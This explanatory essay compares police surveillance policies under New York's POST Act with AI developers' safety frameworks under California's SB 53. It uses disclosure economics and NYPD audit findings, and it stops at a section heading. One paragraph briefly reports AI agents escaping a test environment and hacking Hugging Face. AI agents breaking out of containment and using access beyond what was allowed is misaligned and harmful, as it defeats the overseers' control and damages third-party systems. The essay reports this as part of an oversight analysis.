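# Self-published safeguard policies as a substitute for outside oversight

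## What is a self-published safeguard policy, and what would outside oversight add?

A self-published safeguard policy is a document in which an organisation sets out its own rules and safeguards for a technology it builds or uses. Police departments publish them for facial recognition, drones and licence plate readers, and companies that build the most powerful AI systems publish them for their models. Readers have to take much of what these policies say on trust, because the organisation that describes the safeguards also operates them and usually holds most of the evidence about whether they work.

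Outside oversight is scrutiny by a body that the organisation does not control and that can obtain evidence, publish findings or impose consequences. A city inspector general, a regulator and a court can all qualify, though few bodies hold all three powers. Organisations sometimes cite their published policies as a reason they need no overseer. Whether the public should accept that argument depends on how accurate the policies are and who can check them.

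### A police policy and an AI framework

The New York City Police Department (NYPD) must publish an "impact and use policy" for each surveillance technology it operates. Its facial recognition policy covers a routine procedure in which an investigator sends a photo of an unknown suspect to a specialist unit, which uses software to compare it with a repository of police photos. The policy bars the unit from comparing the photo with images outside that repository without approval. The Legal Aid Society (2025), which defends New Yorkers who cannot afford a lawyer, quoted this rule in a letter to city investigators about suspected violations.

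The rule is close to a checkable commitment, a promise specific enough that an outsider with access could tell whether the organisation kept it. An auditor could compare the search logs with the approval records to look for searches that had no approval. Members of the public who don't have these records have little way to check whether the organisation follows the rule.

An AI developer's self-published safeguard policy is its safety framework, which sets out how the company will test its strongest models and what it will do if they prove dangerous. These frameworks commonly set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards must apply. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the framework as committing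 OpenAI to assess each new model in four categories (offensive hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and to assign a risk tier from one to three in each. Each tier has its own precautions.

Outsiders can check part of this by reading the system card, a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards that developers publish with each model. They can see whether the card gives four tiers, but judging whether the tiers are the right ones is much harder and takes access to the test results and probably to the model.

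### Who requires the policy, who writes it and who checks it

Many self-published safeguard policies are only partly voluntary, though people often call them "voluntary". Who requires the organisation to publish, who chooses the content, and who checks whether the organisation follows it are separate questions. In both New York and California, legislators require publication but leave most of the writing to the organisation.

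The New York City Council enacted the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act as *Local Law 65 of 2020*. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the full text. The table sets out the core duties under both laws.

| | POST Act (New York City) | SB 53 (California) |
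|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | The NYPD, for each surveillance technology | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations |
| Required topics | Ten, including capabilities, rules of use, data retention, outside access, training, internal audits and unequal effects on protected groups | Ten, including capability thresholds, precautions, use of outside assessors, security of unreleased models and risks from the company's own internal use |
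| Timing | A draft 90 days before first use, then 45 days for public comment | A framework that the developer reviews yearly, plus a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments and their results |
| Changes | An addendum for each enhancement or undisclosed use | The new text and a justification within 30 days of any material change |
| Who checks | The city's commissioner of investigation, every year | No routine inspector; developers send incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services |
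| Consequences | Published findings and recommendations | A civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek |

The POST Act sets the topics each policy must cover, but the police write the policies themselves. The police commissioner must "consider" public comments but need not adopt any, and neither the council nor a court has to approve the result. The NYPD says comments on its first drafts led it to strengthen the policies, for instance by clarifying when officers need a court's authorisation. That may well be true, but the department decided for itself whether to make those changes.

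Auditors have the same difficulty later in the process. The commissioner of investigation, whose department houses an inspector general for the NYPD, must assess whether officers comply with the policies and describe known or suspected violations, but the Act attaches no penalty to these findings. In 2023, the inspector general made 17 recommendations about the NYPD's gang database. The police accepted 11, rejected five and left one under consideration, according to the NYC Department of Investigation.

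Legislators who can't write police policies themselves can still require them to include specific information, as the New York City Council did in 2025. *Local Law 56 of 2025* requires the police department to name every outside body that has access to the data. The earlier law required it to disclose only whether any outside bodies had access and what kind they were. The department must now also identify each technology's manufacturer and product, unless doing so would endanger people or an investigation, and it must write separate policies for technologies that differ in function. It reissued nearly all of its policies on 4 February 2026.

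SB 53 gives AI developers more freedom over what their frameworks say than over whether they follow them. A covered company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" each of the ten topics, which falls well short of a minimum standard. On a literal reading, a company could address the topic of outside assessors by explaining why it relies very little on them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, confirms that the bill sets no specific standards for the disclosures. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, told Forlini, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

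Once the company has chosen the rules in its framework, though, the law requires it to follow them. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless the company made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. These duties cover only catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A developer's promises about lesser harms fall outside the required framework.

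California's law includes a penalty, which New York's lacks, but it has no inspector like New York's to gather evidence of violations. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The law now relies on information from the companies themselves, much of it confidential, and on legal protection for certain employees who report dangers or violations.

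### How a policy can fail as a description

Some policies are too vague to test. The first audit under the POST Act, the NYC Department of Investigation's *An Assessment of NYPD's Response to the POST Act* (2022), objected to boilerplate in the NYPD's policies. Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance biometrics it deploys* reports that 83 percent of the policies shared the same language in the section on rules of use. Wording that fits most of a department's equipment tells a reader little about any one device and is very hard to violate.

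A policy can be accurate and still omit important information. Until February 2026 the NYPD covered several kinds of remote-controlled robot, including a submersible one, under its policy for "situational awareness cameras". The robots may carry cameras, but a resident who wanted to know whether the police had robots would have had no obvious reason to open that document. Outsiders have trouble spotting omissions because the text contains no false statement to contradict.

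An organisation may also simply not do what it wrote. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI broke SB 53 in this way, by releasing models without the risk tiers it had committed to assigning. Forlini found no tiers in the system cards of three releases between June and September 2026. OpenAI replied that it is "confident" in its compliance and pointed to its older Preparedness Framework, under which it did publish assessments. The Midas Project answers that the older framework has no category for loss of control. When a company has two overlapping frameworks, readers also have to work out which one it expects to be held to.

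The hardest failure to detect is an organisation changing its policy when the policy starts to constrain it. Suppose a developer promises to stop at a certain capability threshold, then raises the threshold when its model is about to cross it. The published text describes the company's rules correctly before and after the change, but anyone who relied on the earlier promise got nothing from it.

Revisions alone prove little, because any organisation must update its policy as its technology changes to keep it accurate. In citymeetings.nyc's *NYPD's compliance efforts with the POST Act* (2025), Michael Gerber, testifying for the police, counted 37 policies and 16 amendments since 2020. He attributed the amendments to changes of policy, new deployments or corrections of errors. These are legitimate reasons, but the revision history in the NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026) policy describes an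 October 2023 addendum as an update "to reflect current policies and functions". That does not show whether the department recorded a new rule promptly or updated the text after practice had already changed. SB 53 partly addresses this problem by requiring a justification for each material change, while the POST Act requires a description of the new use but no reasons.

### What audits, incidents and records can reveal

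An auditor compares an organisation's published policies with its practice. Checking the policies against an inventory of equipment or a list of contracts can reveal vagueness and omissions. If the organisation kept records, an auditor can also conduct a compliance review, which assesses whether it followed its own published policy. Sometimes the records are inadequate for such a review. According to Biometric Update, the inspector general could not audit the NYPD's facial recognition processes because of the way agencies submitted requests and because staff altered images before searching. An embedded assessment helps by giving independent evaluators employee-like access to an AI developer's systems, staff and documents, so they can look for evidence that nobody thought to hand over.

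A police department can comply with a disclosure law by accurately describing weak safeguards, so a finding of compliance does not show that the safeguards are adequate. The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* describes a November 2026 report in which the inspector general concluded that the NYPD largely complies with the POST Act but identified gaps in training, oversight and record keeping for facial recognition.

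Incidents are valuable evidence because they come to light without anyone's permission. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams after using facial recognition in a public lewdness case. Williams is 6 feet 2 inches tall, and he says the man police wanted was 5 feet 6. He spent two days in custody before the case collapsed. An incident like this shows that the safeguards did not prevent a particular harm. It can't show by itself whether officers broke a rule, followed a bad one or acted where no rule applied, and each possibility calls for a different remedy.

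The same ambiguity can extend to the law. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment. The agents had then hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state did not consider the break-in serious enough to trigger SB 53's reporting duty. That could happen because most of the incidents the statute counts involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The California Attorney General's Office still sued, alleging in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

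Leaked or released records are better at showing what an organisation knew and when. CounterVortex's *NYPD documents reveal 'surveillance abuses'*, an account on a small news site, reports, citing internal records, that the department stopped tracking the accuracy of facial recognition in 2015 after finding the error rates too high, but kept using the technology. If that is right, the records reveal an omission that neither the policy text nor a wrongful arrest could have revealed. Records can also show whether a rule changed before or after the practice did. But whoever leaks or requests documents chooses them for a purpose, and a single striking email may be poor evidence of ordinary practice.

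### Replacing an overseer or equipping one

Disclosure substitutes for oversight when an organisation points to its published rules instead of an outside checker, and lawmakers or the public accept them as enough. In the extreme case, known as regulatory pre-emption by self-regulation, an industry adopts its own rules, and public rules become weaker or are never made.

Disclosure can also complement outside oversight by giving an overseer a standard to check against. Supporters of the POST Act argued for it on these grounds. In his testimony to the council, privacy advocate Albert Fox Cahn (2019) argued that the Act would secure the council's role in reviewing when and how the police use surveillance tools, after years in which private and federal money had let the department buy them without telling the city's lawmakers. He stressed that the Act would not ban any of these tools.

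The Legal Aid letter shows how a published policy and outside oversight can complement each other. In it, the lawyers quoted the NYPD's own rule on facial recognition and asked the investigators to report their findings in the next annual audit. The November 2026 audit report included an August 2025 letter from Legal Aid that describes Williams's arrest. The lawyers would have had less basis for alleging a breach without the published rule, and if there had been no auditor, they would have had to find another official with a duty to examine the complaint.

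In the findings that open SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that publishing a voluntary framework was already industry practice among the major AI developers, but judged that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. The law made the practice compulsory. But a company that writes its own rules and can be penalized for breaking them has a reason to promise less and to word its promises more loosely, because the attorney general can't enforce a threshold that the company never wrote down.

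## Why might an organisation describe its own safeguards truthfully, and when does that reasoning fail?

The threat of a penalty gives an organisation a reason to promise little, but other incentives encourage it to describe its safeguards fully and accurately. Economists have studied these incentives since at least the early 1980s, mostly by modelling sellers who know more about their products than buyers do. An organisation similarly knows more about the quality of its safeguards than the public does, so these models help show when readers can rely on a self-published policy.

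### The case for self-description

An organisation usually knows its own technology best. An AI developer has run the tests and kept the logs, and a police unit knows which steps its analysts skip when they are busy. An outsider writing the rules would start with less information and could easily ban something harmless or miss something dangerous.

The organisation can also correct its rules quickly. A company that finds a flaw in one of its safety tests can rewrite its framework within weeks, whereas a legislature may need a year or more to amend a statute. OpenAI made three model releases between June and September 2026, and a legislature would be unlikely to revise a testing rule between one release and the next.

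Reputation can also keep sellers honest, as *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) modelled. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) summarises the reasoning. Sellers expect to charge more than their goods cost to make, and they keep quality high to protect those future profits. An AI developer that sells to banks and hospitals has a lot of future profit to lose. A police department has less at stake because residents can't switch to a competitor, though the city council sets its budget and juries decide whether to believe its officers.

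Reputation only works if people eventually find out how good the product was. The owner of a badly made car finds out when it breaks down. Users of an AI model may never learn that its developer skipped a safety test, and safeguards against a rare disaster can be useless for years before anything exposes them.

### Why silence can give a firm away

One argument for trusting self-description applies even when an organisation has no reputation to protect. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considered a monopolist that will never deal with the same customers again, and so has the strongest reason to mislead. He showed that even this seller may reveal everything it knows. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, turned the argument into what he called a persuasion game, and suggested that the players could be a regulated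 firm and its regulator.

Suppose ten firms have safeguards rated from 1 (worst) to 10 (best), with one firm at each rating. Each firm knows its own rating, but the public knows only the range. Every firm wants the public to think as highly of it as possible. It can publish its rating with proof or say nothing, but it can't lie. If all ten stay silent, the public can only assume that each is average.

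| Firms still silent | Rating the public assumes for each | Firms that gain by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 6 to 10 |
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | None |

Firm 1 has no reason to publish, but its silence now reveals that its safeguards are the weakest. Economists call this process unravelling. Each firm can work out in advance where it leads, so the firms don't have to go through it round by round.

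The same reasoning applies to vague statements. Grossman imagined someone selling closed boxes of apples who says a box contains "at least six". Buyers should conclude that it contains exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. A firm that describes its safeguards as "at least a 4" should expect the public to treat them as a 4.

If unravelling worked this well in practice, governments would need to punish lies but not compel disclosure. Grossman drew that conclusion for cases where disclosure costs nothing, and warned readers to treat it with "extreme caution" elsewhere. The result also requires claims that outsiders can verify and an audience that distrusts silence. Safeguard policies often fall short on all three conditions.

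### When disclosure is costly

Suppose that publishing proof hurts each firm as much as losing two rating points would, perhaps because it takes staff time or reveals secrets. The process then stops halfway. Once firms 6 to 10 have published, the public assumes that the silent firms rate 3. Firm 5 could prove that it deserves a 5, but the two-point loss would leave it at 3, no better off than if it had said nothing.

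Costs don't always have this effect. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, showed that full disclosure can survive moderate costs when terrible outcomes are fairly common, because the public then thinks so badly of silent firms that almost any firm would rather disclose. They also fitted their model to managers' earnings forecasts and estimated that disclosure costs were high on average and varied widely between firms, yet managers still published a good deal of bad news. This is some evidence for the optimists, although investors soon learn the actual earnings and can compare them with the forecast.

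AI developers may have an unusual reason to withhold safety warnings, because a warning can reveal how far ahead they are. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, modelled a laboratory that finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. If it publishes a warning, defenders can protect themselves, but a rival may infer that the laboratory has made a breakthrough and speed up its own research. In the model, the laboratories with the most valuable leads, which are probably the ones the public would most want to hear from, withhold warnings more often because they have the most to lose.

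Rewarding laboratories for reporting would only partly solve this problem. In a wide range of the model's cases, a larger reward produces more warnings but also makes the rival more likely to speed up after each one. But Ding found that voluntary warnings reduce the expected risk of an accident when a laboratory reports only to prevent one. The model is purely theoretical, and Ding notes that public records can't establish whether Anthropic's April 2026 warning about its Claude Mythos Preview model changed OpenAI's release schedule.

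### When silence has an innocent explanation

The public can draw conclusions from a firm's silence only if it knows that the firm has something to disclose. Milgrom pointed out that his result effectively requires the buyer to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." A firm that publishes no test result may never have run the test.

Weak firms can conceal their ratings by staying silent if the public can't tell whether a silent firm has measured its safeguards. Suppose half of firms have never done so and have nothing to publish. Firms that know they rate 5 or more still disclose. The silent firms then include those that know they rate 4 or less and the unmeasured firms, which are average as a group. The public's best estimate for a silent firm is about 4.6, so a firm that knows it rates 4 does better by saying nothing.

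An organisation can also give itself an excuse for not publishing results by not measuring them. If the NYPD did stop tracking the accuracy of its facial recognition in 2015, as internal records reportedly show, it could later say truthfully that it had no current error rate to publish. A law that requires organisations to disclose their results does little to prevent this unless it also requires them to run the tests.

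### When the audience is too trusting

Unravelling also depends on the public thinking worse of silent firms, which people often don't do enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple disclosure game in a laboratory. Players with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many of the other players were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Those who withheld information had accurate beliefs, on average, about how the other players would react.

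In the ten-firm example, firms 1 to 5 could stay silent indefinitely if the public kept treating silent firms as average. People might become more suspicious with feedback, but they seldom learn how good a safeguard actually is after reading about it.

Readers also have limited attention. Milgrom found that when a buyer can absorb only a few facts out of many, the seller may report the most favourable ones. A busy legislator with a long system card seems to be in a similar position to that buyer. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, say that AI companies can highlight good benchmark scores and say little about safety risks. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that AI companies can attract more users with cues of trustworthiness than with information that users could verify.

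Incomplete disclosure can still be useful. In an experiment by Erlei and colleagues, participants chose from a pool of AI systems, some of them poor. Participants who saw each system's accuracy score avoided the poor systems much more often than those who saw nothing, even though the experimenters hid a second score that also mattered. But the experimenters decided which score to show, and the score they showed was always true. A company that decides for itself will tend to pick the score that makes it look best.

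### When nobody can check the claim

This reasoning depends on the firms being unable to lie. If nobody can verify a rating, all ten firms can claim to be a 10, and a sensible public will ignore the claims and go back to assuming that each firm is a 5.5. The best firms lose the most because they cannot prove that they are better than the rest.

Economists call unverifiable statements that require no effort or expense to make "cheap talk". Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) explains why it is sometimes informative, using the example of a worker who would be miserable in a job beyond her ability. She has no reason to exaggerate, so her employer can believe what she says about herself. If she wanted the harder job regardless, perhaps because it paid better, the employer would learn nothing from her claims.

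In most cases, the speaker's and listener's interests only partly align. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that the speaker then reveals only a broad range in which the truth lies, and that communication can become more informative as their interests get closer.

Suppose each of the ten firms wants the public to rate it one point too high, but no more, because customers who overrate its safeguards will rely on them too heavily and blame the firm when the safeguards fail. Firms 1 to 3 could then call themselves "weak" and firms 4 to 10 "strong", and the public would assume a rating of 2 for a weak firm and 7 for a strong one. Firm 3 wants to be rated 4. Calling itself weak puts it two points below that and calling itself strong puts it three points above, so it admits to being weak. If each firm wanted to look three points better than it was, no such division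 would hold, because some firm in the weak group would always prefer to call itself strong.

On this reasoning, an AI developer's statements deserve more trust when they concern dangers that would also ruin the developer than when they concern harms that fall mainly on other people. Similarly, police and residents both want officers to arrest the right person, but the police may have much less interest in telling residents how widely they use a surveillance tool.

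A firm that can't prove its quality in advance may still be able to offer a warranty, which Grossman saw as a substitute for disclosure. A carmaker can't easily prove that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down, which would be expensive for a maker of bad cars. A warranty requires a failure that both sides can observe. It also requires a seller that can afford to pay, which is doubtful for the catastrophic risks that SB 53 covers.

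### When a false claim pays

Most real statements about safeguards are neither impossible to fake nor free to fake. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, modelled this middle ground, where a liar bears some cost, such as the risk that an audit will expose the lie and lead to a penalty. For an organisation that cares only about money, a false claim pays when:

gain from the claim > chance of detection × penalty

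Suppose a developer can gain $5 million by releasing a model a few weeks early and falsely claiming to have completed the tests it promised. Suppose also a 20 percent chance that the attorney general finds out and wins a $1 million penalty, the most that SB 53 allows for one violation. The expected penalty is $200,000, so the gain is 25 times larger. Even if the penalty were certain, the company would come out $4 million ahead. At a 20 percent chance, the penalty would have to exceed $25 million to make the lie unprofitable.

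I chose the gain and the chance of detection for illustration,

 and a smaller gain would reverse the result: a lie worth $150,000 would not justify the risk.

Lost business could deter the company even where the fine does not. In the $5 million example, the company would have to expect to lose more than $24 million in future profits if the lie came out. SB 53 requires a safety framework only from developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, so $24 million is less than 5 percent of a year's revenue for any of them, and a scandal could plausibly cost that much. But customers only leave if they find out about the lie, and if the chance of detection fell to 10 percent, the loss needed to deter it would rise to $49 million. Reputation therefore works better alongside outside checks than as a replacement for them.

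Penalties that are too small to stop lying can still limit it. In Kartik's model, bigger lies carry larger penalties, and nearly every firm exaggerates somewhat. The audience expects this and discounts every claim, so a firm that told the truth would seem worse than it is. The strongest firms all claim the top rating because they can't claim anything higher. As penalties increase, claims move closer to the truth.

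### Why careful organisations write vaguely

A penalty for false statements can only apply to statements specific enough to be false. Grossman's example is a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. This claim is hard to verify, mainly because the doctor hasn't said what "best" means.

A rule for facial recognition searches could require a supervisor to approve every search in writing, or it could require only "appropriate supervision". A department that runs 10,000 searches a year and obtains written approval for 99 percent of them will break the specific rule 100 times, and its own logs will contain the proof. A department that barely supervises its analysts may never clearly break the vague rule. A lawyer worried about being sued will therefore prefer the vague rule, even if the department's practice is good.

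The unravelling argument implies that readers should assume the worst about an organisation that writes vaguely. But if well-run organisations also have a legal reason to be vague, readers can't assume this with much confidence. Higher penalties for false statements may therefore make specific claims more accurate but rarer. Laws that require organisations to disclose particular facts, as New York's now does, can limit this effect.

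Legal exposure can also lead organisations to publish too much. Grossman discussed US securities law, which requires companies that issue new stock to disclose every fact that matters to a buyer. Because disappointed buyers may sue over an omission, companies publish an enormous amount, some of it irrelevant, and buyers then struggle to tell good companies from bad ones. An AI developer under a broad disclosure duty could likewise publish a system card so long that the important test results are hard to find.

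### When a promise becomes expensive to keep

An organisation can make a promise in good faith and still have a strong reason to break it later. Suppose a developer promises to delay any model that crosses a certain capability threshold. It thinks there is a 10 percent chance that one will do so in the next two years, and that a delay would cost $200 million, so the expected cost of the promise is $20 million. If the promise earns $30 million worth of trust from customers and lawmakers, the developer gains by making it and can sincerely intend to keep it.

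If a model crosses the threshold, the company faces the whole $200 million cost, and it has already received much of the benefit. It now has a financial reason to keep the promise only if breaking it would cost more than $200 million in penalties and lost trust. Competition may make this worse, because a company that expects to lose its market to a rival if it delays has less future profit to protect, and so may care less about its reputation when the time comes to keep the promise.

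A company may not need to break its promise, because SB 53 lets it rewrite its framework if it gives a justification. Being able to revise rules quickly is one of the main advantages of self-published policies, but it also makes it easy to drop a rule that has become inconvenient. A penalty for lying doesn't prevent this, since the company may have told the truth throughout.

### Evidence that would favour one account over the other

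Both the optimistic and the pessimistic accounts predict that organisations will publish polished policies and that the public will hear about few violations. These observations therefore give little reason to prefer one account over the other, especially where nobody is looking for violations.

Who reports bad news first is more informative. If organisations tend to be truthful about their safeguards, they should often publish unflattering results before anyone else finds them, as the managers studied by Bertomeu and colleagues did with poor earnings. Otherwise, most bad news should emerge through lawsuits, leaks and audits.

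An organisation that makes honest mistakes should understate its safeguards about as often as it overstates them. If auditors find that nearly every error flatters the organisation, carelessness is a poor explanation. Pessimists would also expect the claims that outsiders can't check to be more flattering than those they can, but outsiders would only see this pattern when an incident or a court case opened records that had been closed.

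Unravelling works only if customers, city councils and regulators treat organisations that disclose little noticeably worse than those that disclose a lot. Otherwise, organisations with weak safeguards have no reason to disclose them.

Changes to the policies provide another test. If companies replace numbers and deadlines with looser wording soon after a law makes their promises enforceable, legal exposure is a likely cause. A single revision proves little, but a series of revisions would be much harder to defend if each weakened a rule shortly before that rule would have forced the company to stop or delay something, particularly if the company rarely tightened its rules at other times.

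## What did auditors find when they checked police surveillance policies?

The inspector general for the NYPD carries out the annual audits that the POST Act requires. The office's first three reports, published between November 2022 and December 2024, contain 32 recommendations but no complete assessment of whether officers followed the policies. The NYPD must reply to each report within 90 days but doesn't have to adopt the recommendations.

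### Why the first audit could not check conduct

For its 2022 audit, the New York City Department of Investigation read all 36 of the NYPD's policies and interviewed police officials, technical experts and advocates who had helped draft the Act. It searched its complaint files for alleged violations of the policies and found none. It went through the licence plate reader policy section by section and looked closely at facial recognition and social media analysis. The inspector general concluded that the NYPD had "largely complied" with the Act, but that the office could not carry out the audit the Act called for.

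Both conclusions can be true because publishing a policy is easier than making it auditable. The NYPD had to provide information under ten headings by a deadline, and it did. An auditor needs a rule that officers could break and a record that would show whether they did. Many of the policies had no such rule, and there was no such record for some technologies.

On data sharing, for example, all 36 policies stated that local, state and federal agencies had "limited access" to police computer systems, which the NYPD granted case by case under written agreements. This identifies the kinds of outside body that can get data, as the Act requires. But an auditor who discovered that a particular federal agency was receiving licence plate records could not have said whether this broke the policy. The NYPD also generally didn't specify which data outsiders could receive or what restrictions applied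 to them, as the Act also requires, so it had "largely" rather than fully complied.

The rules on keeping data were also unclear. Under the licence plate policy, the NYPD kept data for five years, but it kept "case investigation records" for anything from one year to forever, depending on the offence. The policy did not explain when a plate scan became a case record, so an auditor who found a seven-year-old scan would not have known which rule to apply.

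The NYPD's facial recognition records were also incomplete, a problem that better policy wording would not have fixed. The NYPD ran its searches through a portal belonging to a federal anti-drug programme, which held the details of each search, including the software's estimate of how likely each match was. The police kept the original photos, the altered versions they searched with and the lists of possible matches, but did not log individual edits. Staff made some edits in Microsoft Paint, and when they used Photoshop, no policy required them to switch on its edit history. An auditor could therefore see that staff had altered a photo of a suspect's face, but could not reconstruct how, or when during the editing they had run searches. This was a serious gap because bad edits can lead to misidentification.

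Auditors had even less to check for social media analysis, because the NYPD kept no history of what investigators did in the program and did not know whether the company that owned it kept one.

The inspector general was able to test one factual claim. The NYPD's facial recognition policy acknowledged that some algorithms perform worse on certain racial groups, but cited "an important federal government study" as suggesting that human review could reduce the errors. The policy did not name the study, so a member of the public could not have checked the claim without guessing which study the police meant. When the inspector general asked, the NYPD pointed to research by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but the institute had described human efficacy as "beyond the scope" of that work.

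The audit also shows that the public comment period accomplished little. The NYPD received 7,819 comments on its drafts, classed 95 percent of them as potential spam, and said the rest were identical messages from two advocacy groups' websites. Three police lawyers reviewed them. Some commenters had pointed out that "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" have no standard definition. The department responded by deleting both terms from the two policies the inspector general studied closely, so the final versions gave readers less information than the drafts.

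By May 2024 the NYPD had rejected 14 of the audit's 15 recommendations. Jocelyn Strauber, then the commissioner of investigation, testified that this was because her office had asked for more than the Act required, and the Act, as she understood it, had been "hotly negotiated and debated" (citymeetings.nyc, *Reasons for NYPD's lower agreement rate with DOI recommendations*, 2025). The police had a reasonable point. The inspector general had compared New York with places that demand much more, such as Seattle, where the police report on licence plate readers is 353 pages long, but New York's council had not set that standard. Even so, some of the rejected recommendations would only have given auditors what they need to do the job, such as a list of the department's technologies and what each one can do.

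### When is a new tool only an "enhancement"?

The NYPD must take public comments on its policy for a new surveillance technology, but not on an addendum covering an enhancement or new use of an existing one. This gives the department a reason to classify a new technology as an enhancement.

In April 2023 the NYPD announced three "new policing technologies" at a press conference, and it introduced two smartphone apps the same year. It wrote no new policies for any of these five tools. It published five addenda on the day of the press conference, after officers had already used one of the tools, a GPS tracker called StarChase, to follow a stolen car.

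The NYPD defended this approach at a council hearing in December 2023. It argued that a single surveillance technology can come in many models and have a range of uses, and that the Act does not require a separate policy and comment period for each type of hardware. The New York City Department of Investigation accepted part of this argument in its May 2024 report, *An Assessment of NYPD's Compliance with the POST Act*. It concluded that one policy can cover several tools if they are substantially similar in capability and use, and if the policy names each of them. To apply this test, it reviewed the policies and addenda alongside internal orders, training material, purchase records and manufacturers' manuals.

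| Tool | What it does | Was an addendum enough? | Main gaps in the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digidog | Walks on four legs under remote control, carrying cameras and other sensors | No, it needed its own policy | Several capabilities, rules of use, safety risks |
| K5 | Patrols a set route by itself and records video | Yes | Safety risks |
| StarChase | Fires a GPS tracker onto a fleeing car | Yes | Limits on use, safety risks, type of data shared |
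| IDEMIA | Scans fingerprints with a phone camera | Yes | Rules on keeping and accessing data |
| Augmented reality app | Shows police records about the place a phone is pointing at | Yes | Rules on keeping and accessing data |

The NYPD was right about four of the five tools. StarChase launches a projectile at a moving car, but once attached, it tracks the car just as the department's other GPS devices do. The inspector general still found all four addenda incomplete.

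The NYPD published no addendum for Digidog, arguing that its 2021 policy on "situational awareness cameras" already mentioned the robot. According to that policy, Digidog could transmit pictures and sound and carry a two-way conversation. But the department had leased a basic model in 2021, and in 2023 it bought two better ones, each with a thermal camera and an arm that could open doors and lift about 24 pounds. It also bought a laser scanner for making 3D maps and a sensor for detecting dangerous gases.

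Some statements were wrong as well as incomplete. In December 2023 the NYPD wrote that its situational awareness cameras used no biometric measuring technology except for the K5's thermal sensors. The inspector general judged this false because the Digidog robot also has a thermal camera. The department also said it knew of no health and safety issues with the equipment. Digidog's manufacturer, Boston Dynamics, warns in its manuals of broken bones, amputated fingers and death, and advises against using the robot in homes. The NYPD acknowledged sending one into a residential setting in July 2023.

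The published rules were also sometimes stricter and sometimes looser than the department's internal ones. The public policy allowed only the Chief of Department to authorise the use of Digidog, but the operating unit's guide had no such requirement. The guide also banned officers from arming the robot, while the public policy didn't mention arming it. The NYPD told the public that officers could use StarChase without a warrant in urgent circumstances if they had probable cause to suspect a crime, but an internal order limited them to nine categories, such as robbery and stolen vehicles.

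The inspector general could not determine whether officers had followed the policies when they used the K5 in the Times Square subway station. The NYPD supplied only one record of the trial, a deployment plan dated two weeks after the trial had started.

### Drones: a policy that no longer matched the practice

In the third audit, published in December 2024, the New York City Department of Investigation compared policy with practice more directly. The inspector general reviewed the two policies that cover drones, along with federal aviation rules, training materials, manuals and purchase records, and met with police officials.

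The drone policy required a specialist technical unit to operate and supervise every flight, but the transit bureau, the highway unit, the emergency services unit, the counterterrorism division and the Chief of Department's office had all run their own drone programmes without that unit's involvement. The policy also required the head of the drone programme to report to the department's highest-ranking uniformed officer, but the commander of a new drone team reported to a deputy commissioner.

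The NYPD had not disclosed that some of its drones could fly autonomously, map an area in three dimensions, carry two-way conversations or break windows to get into buildings. It had also left out the risk of injury. These omissions mattered more as the fleet grew from 14 drones in 2018 to about 100 in November 2024. The department's own statistics show how quickly its use of them increased:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | January to September 2024 |
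|---|---|---|---|---|
| All drone deployments | 75 | 136 | 540 | 2,871 |
| "Public safety, emergency, or other situation" with the Chief of Department's approval | 0 | 5 | 387 | 817 |
| Sent to urgent calls as a "first responder" | No such category | No such category | No such category | 1,715 |

An auditor would most want to examine the catch-all category in the second row, since its main safeguard is the chief's approval. The inspector general asked for records of every drone deployment in May 2024. Partial records arrived in December, five days before publication, and covered only the transit bureau, which mostly uses drones to look for people riding on top of trains. The office therefore couldn't tell whether the department's drone flights as a whole had complied with the policy.

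The NYPD (2025) accepted all ten of the audit's recommendations the following March, a change from 2022. But all ten were for changes to the text of the department's policy, not to how it flies drones. The inspector general found that other units were flying drones without the specialist unit's supervision, and recommended rewriting the rule to match their practice. This follows from the Act, which requires the auditor to recommend revisions to policies. The new rule will make the policy more accurate, but the public has lost a safeguard if specialist supervision was useful.

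### The council turns recommendations into law

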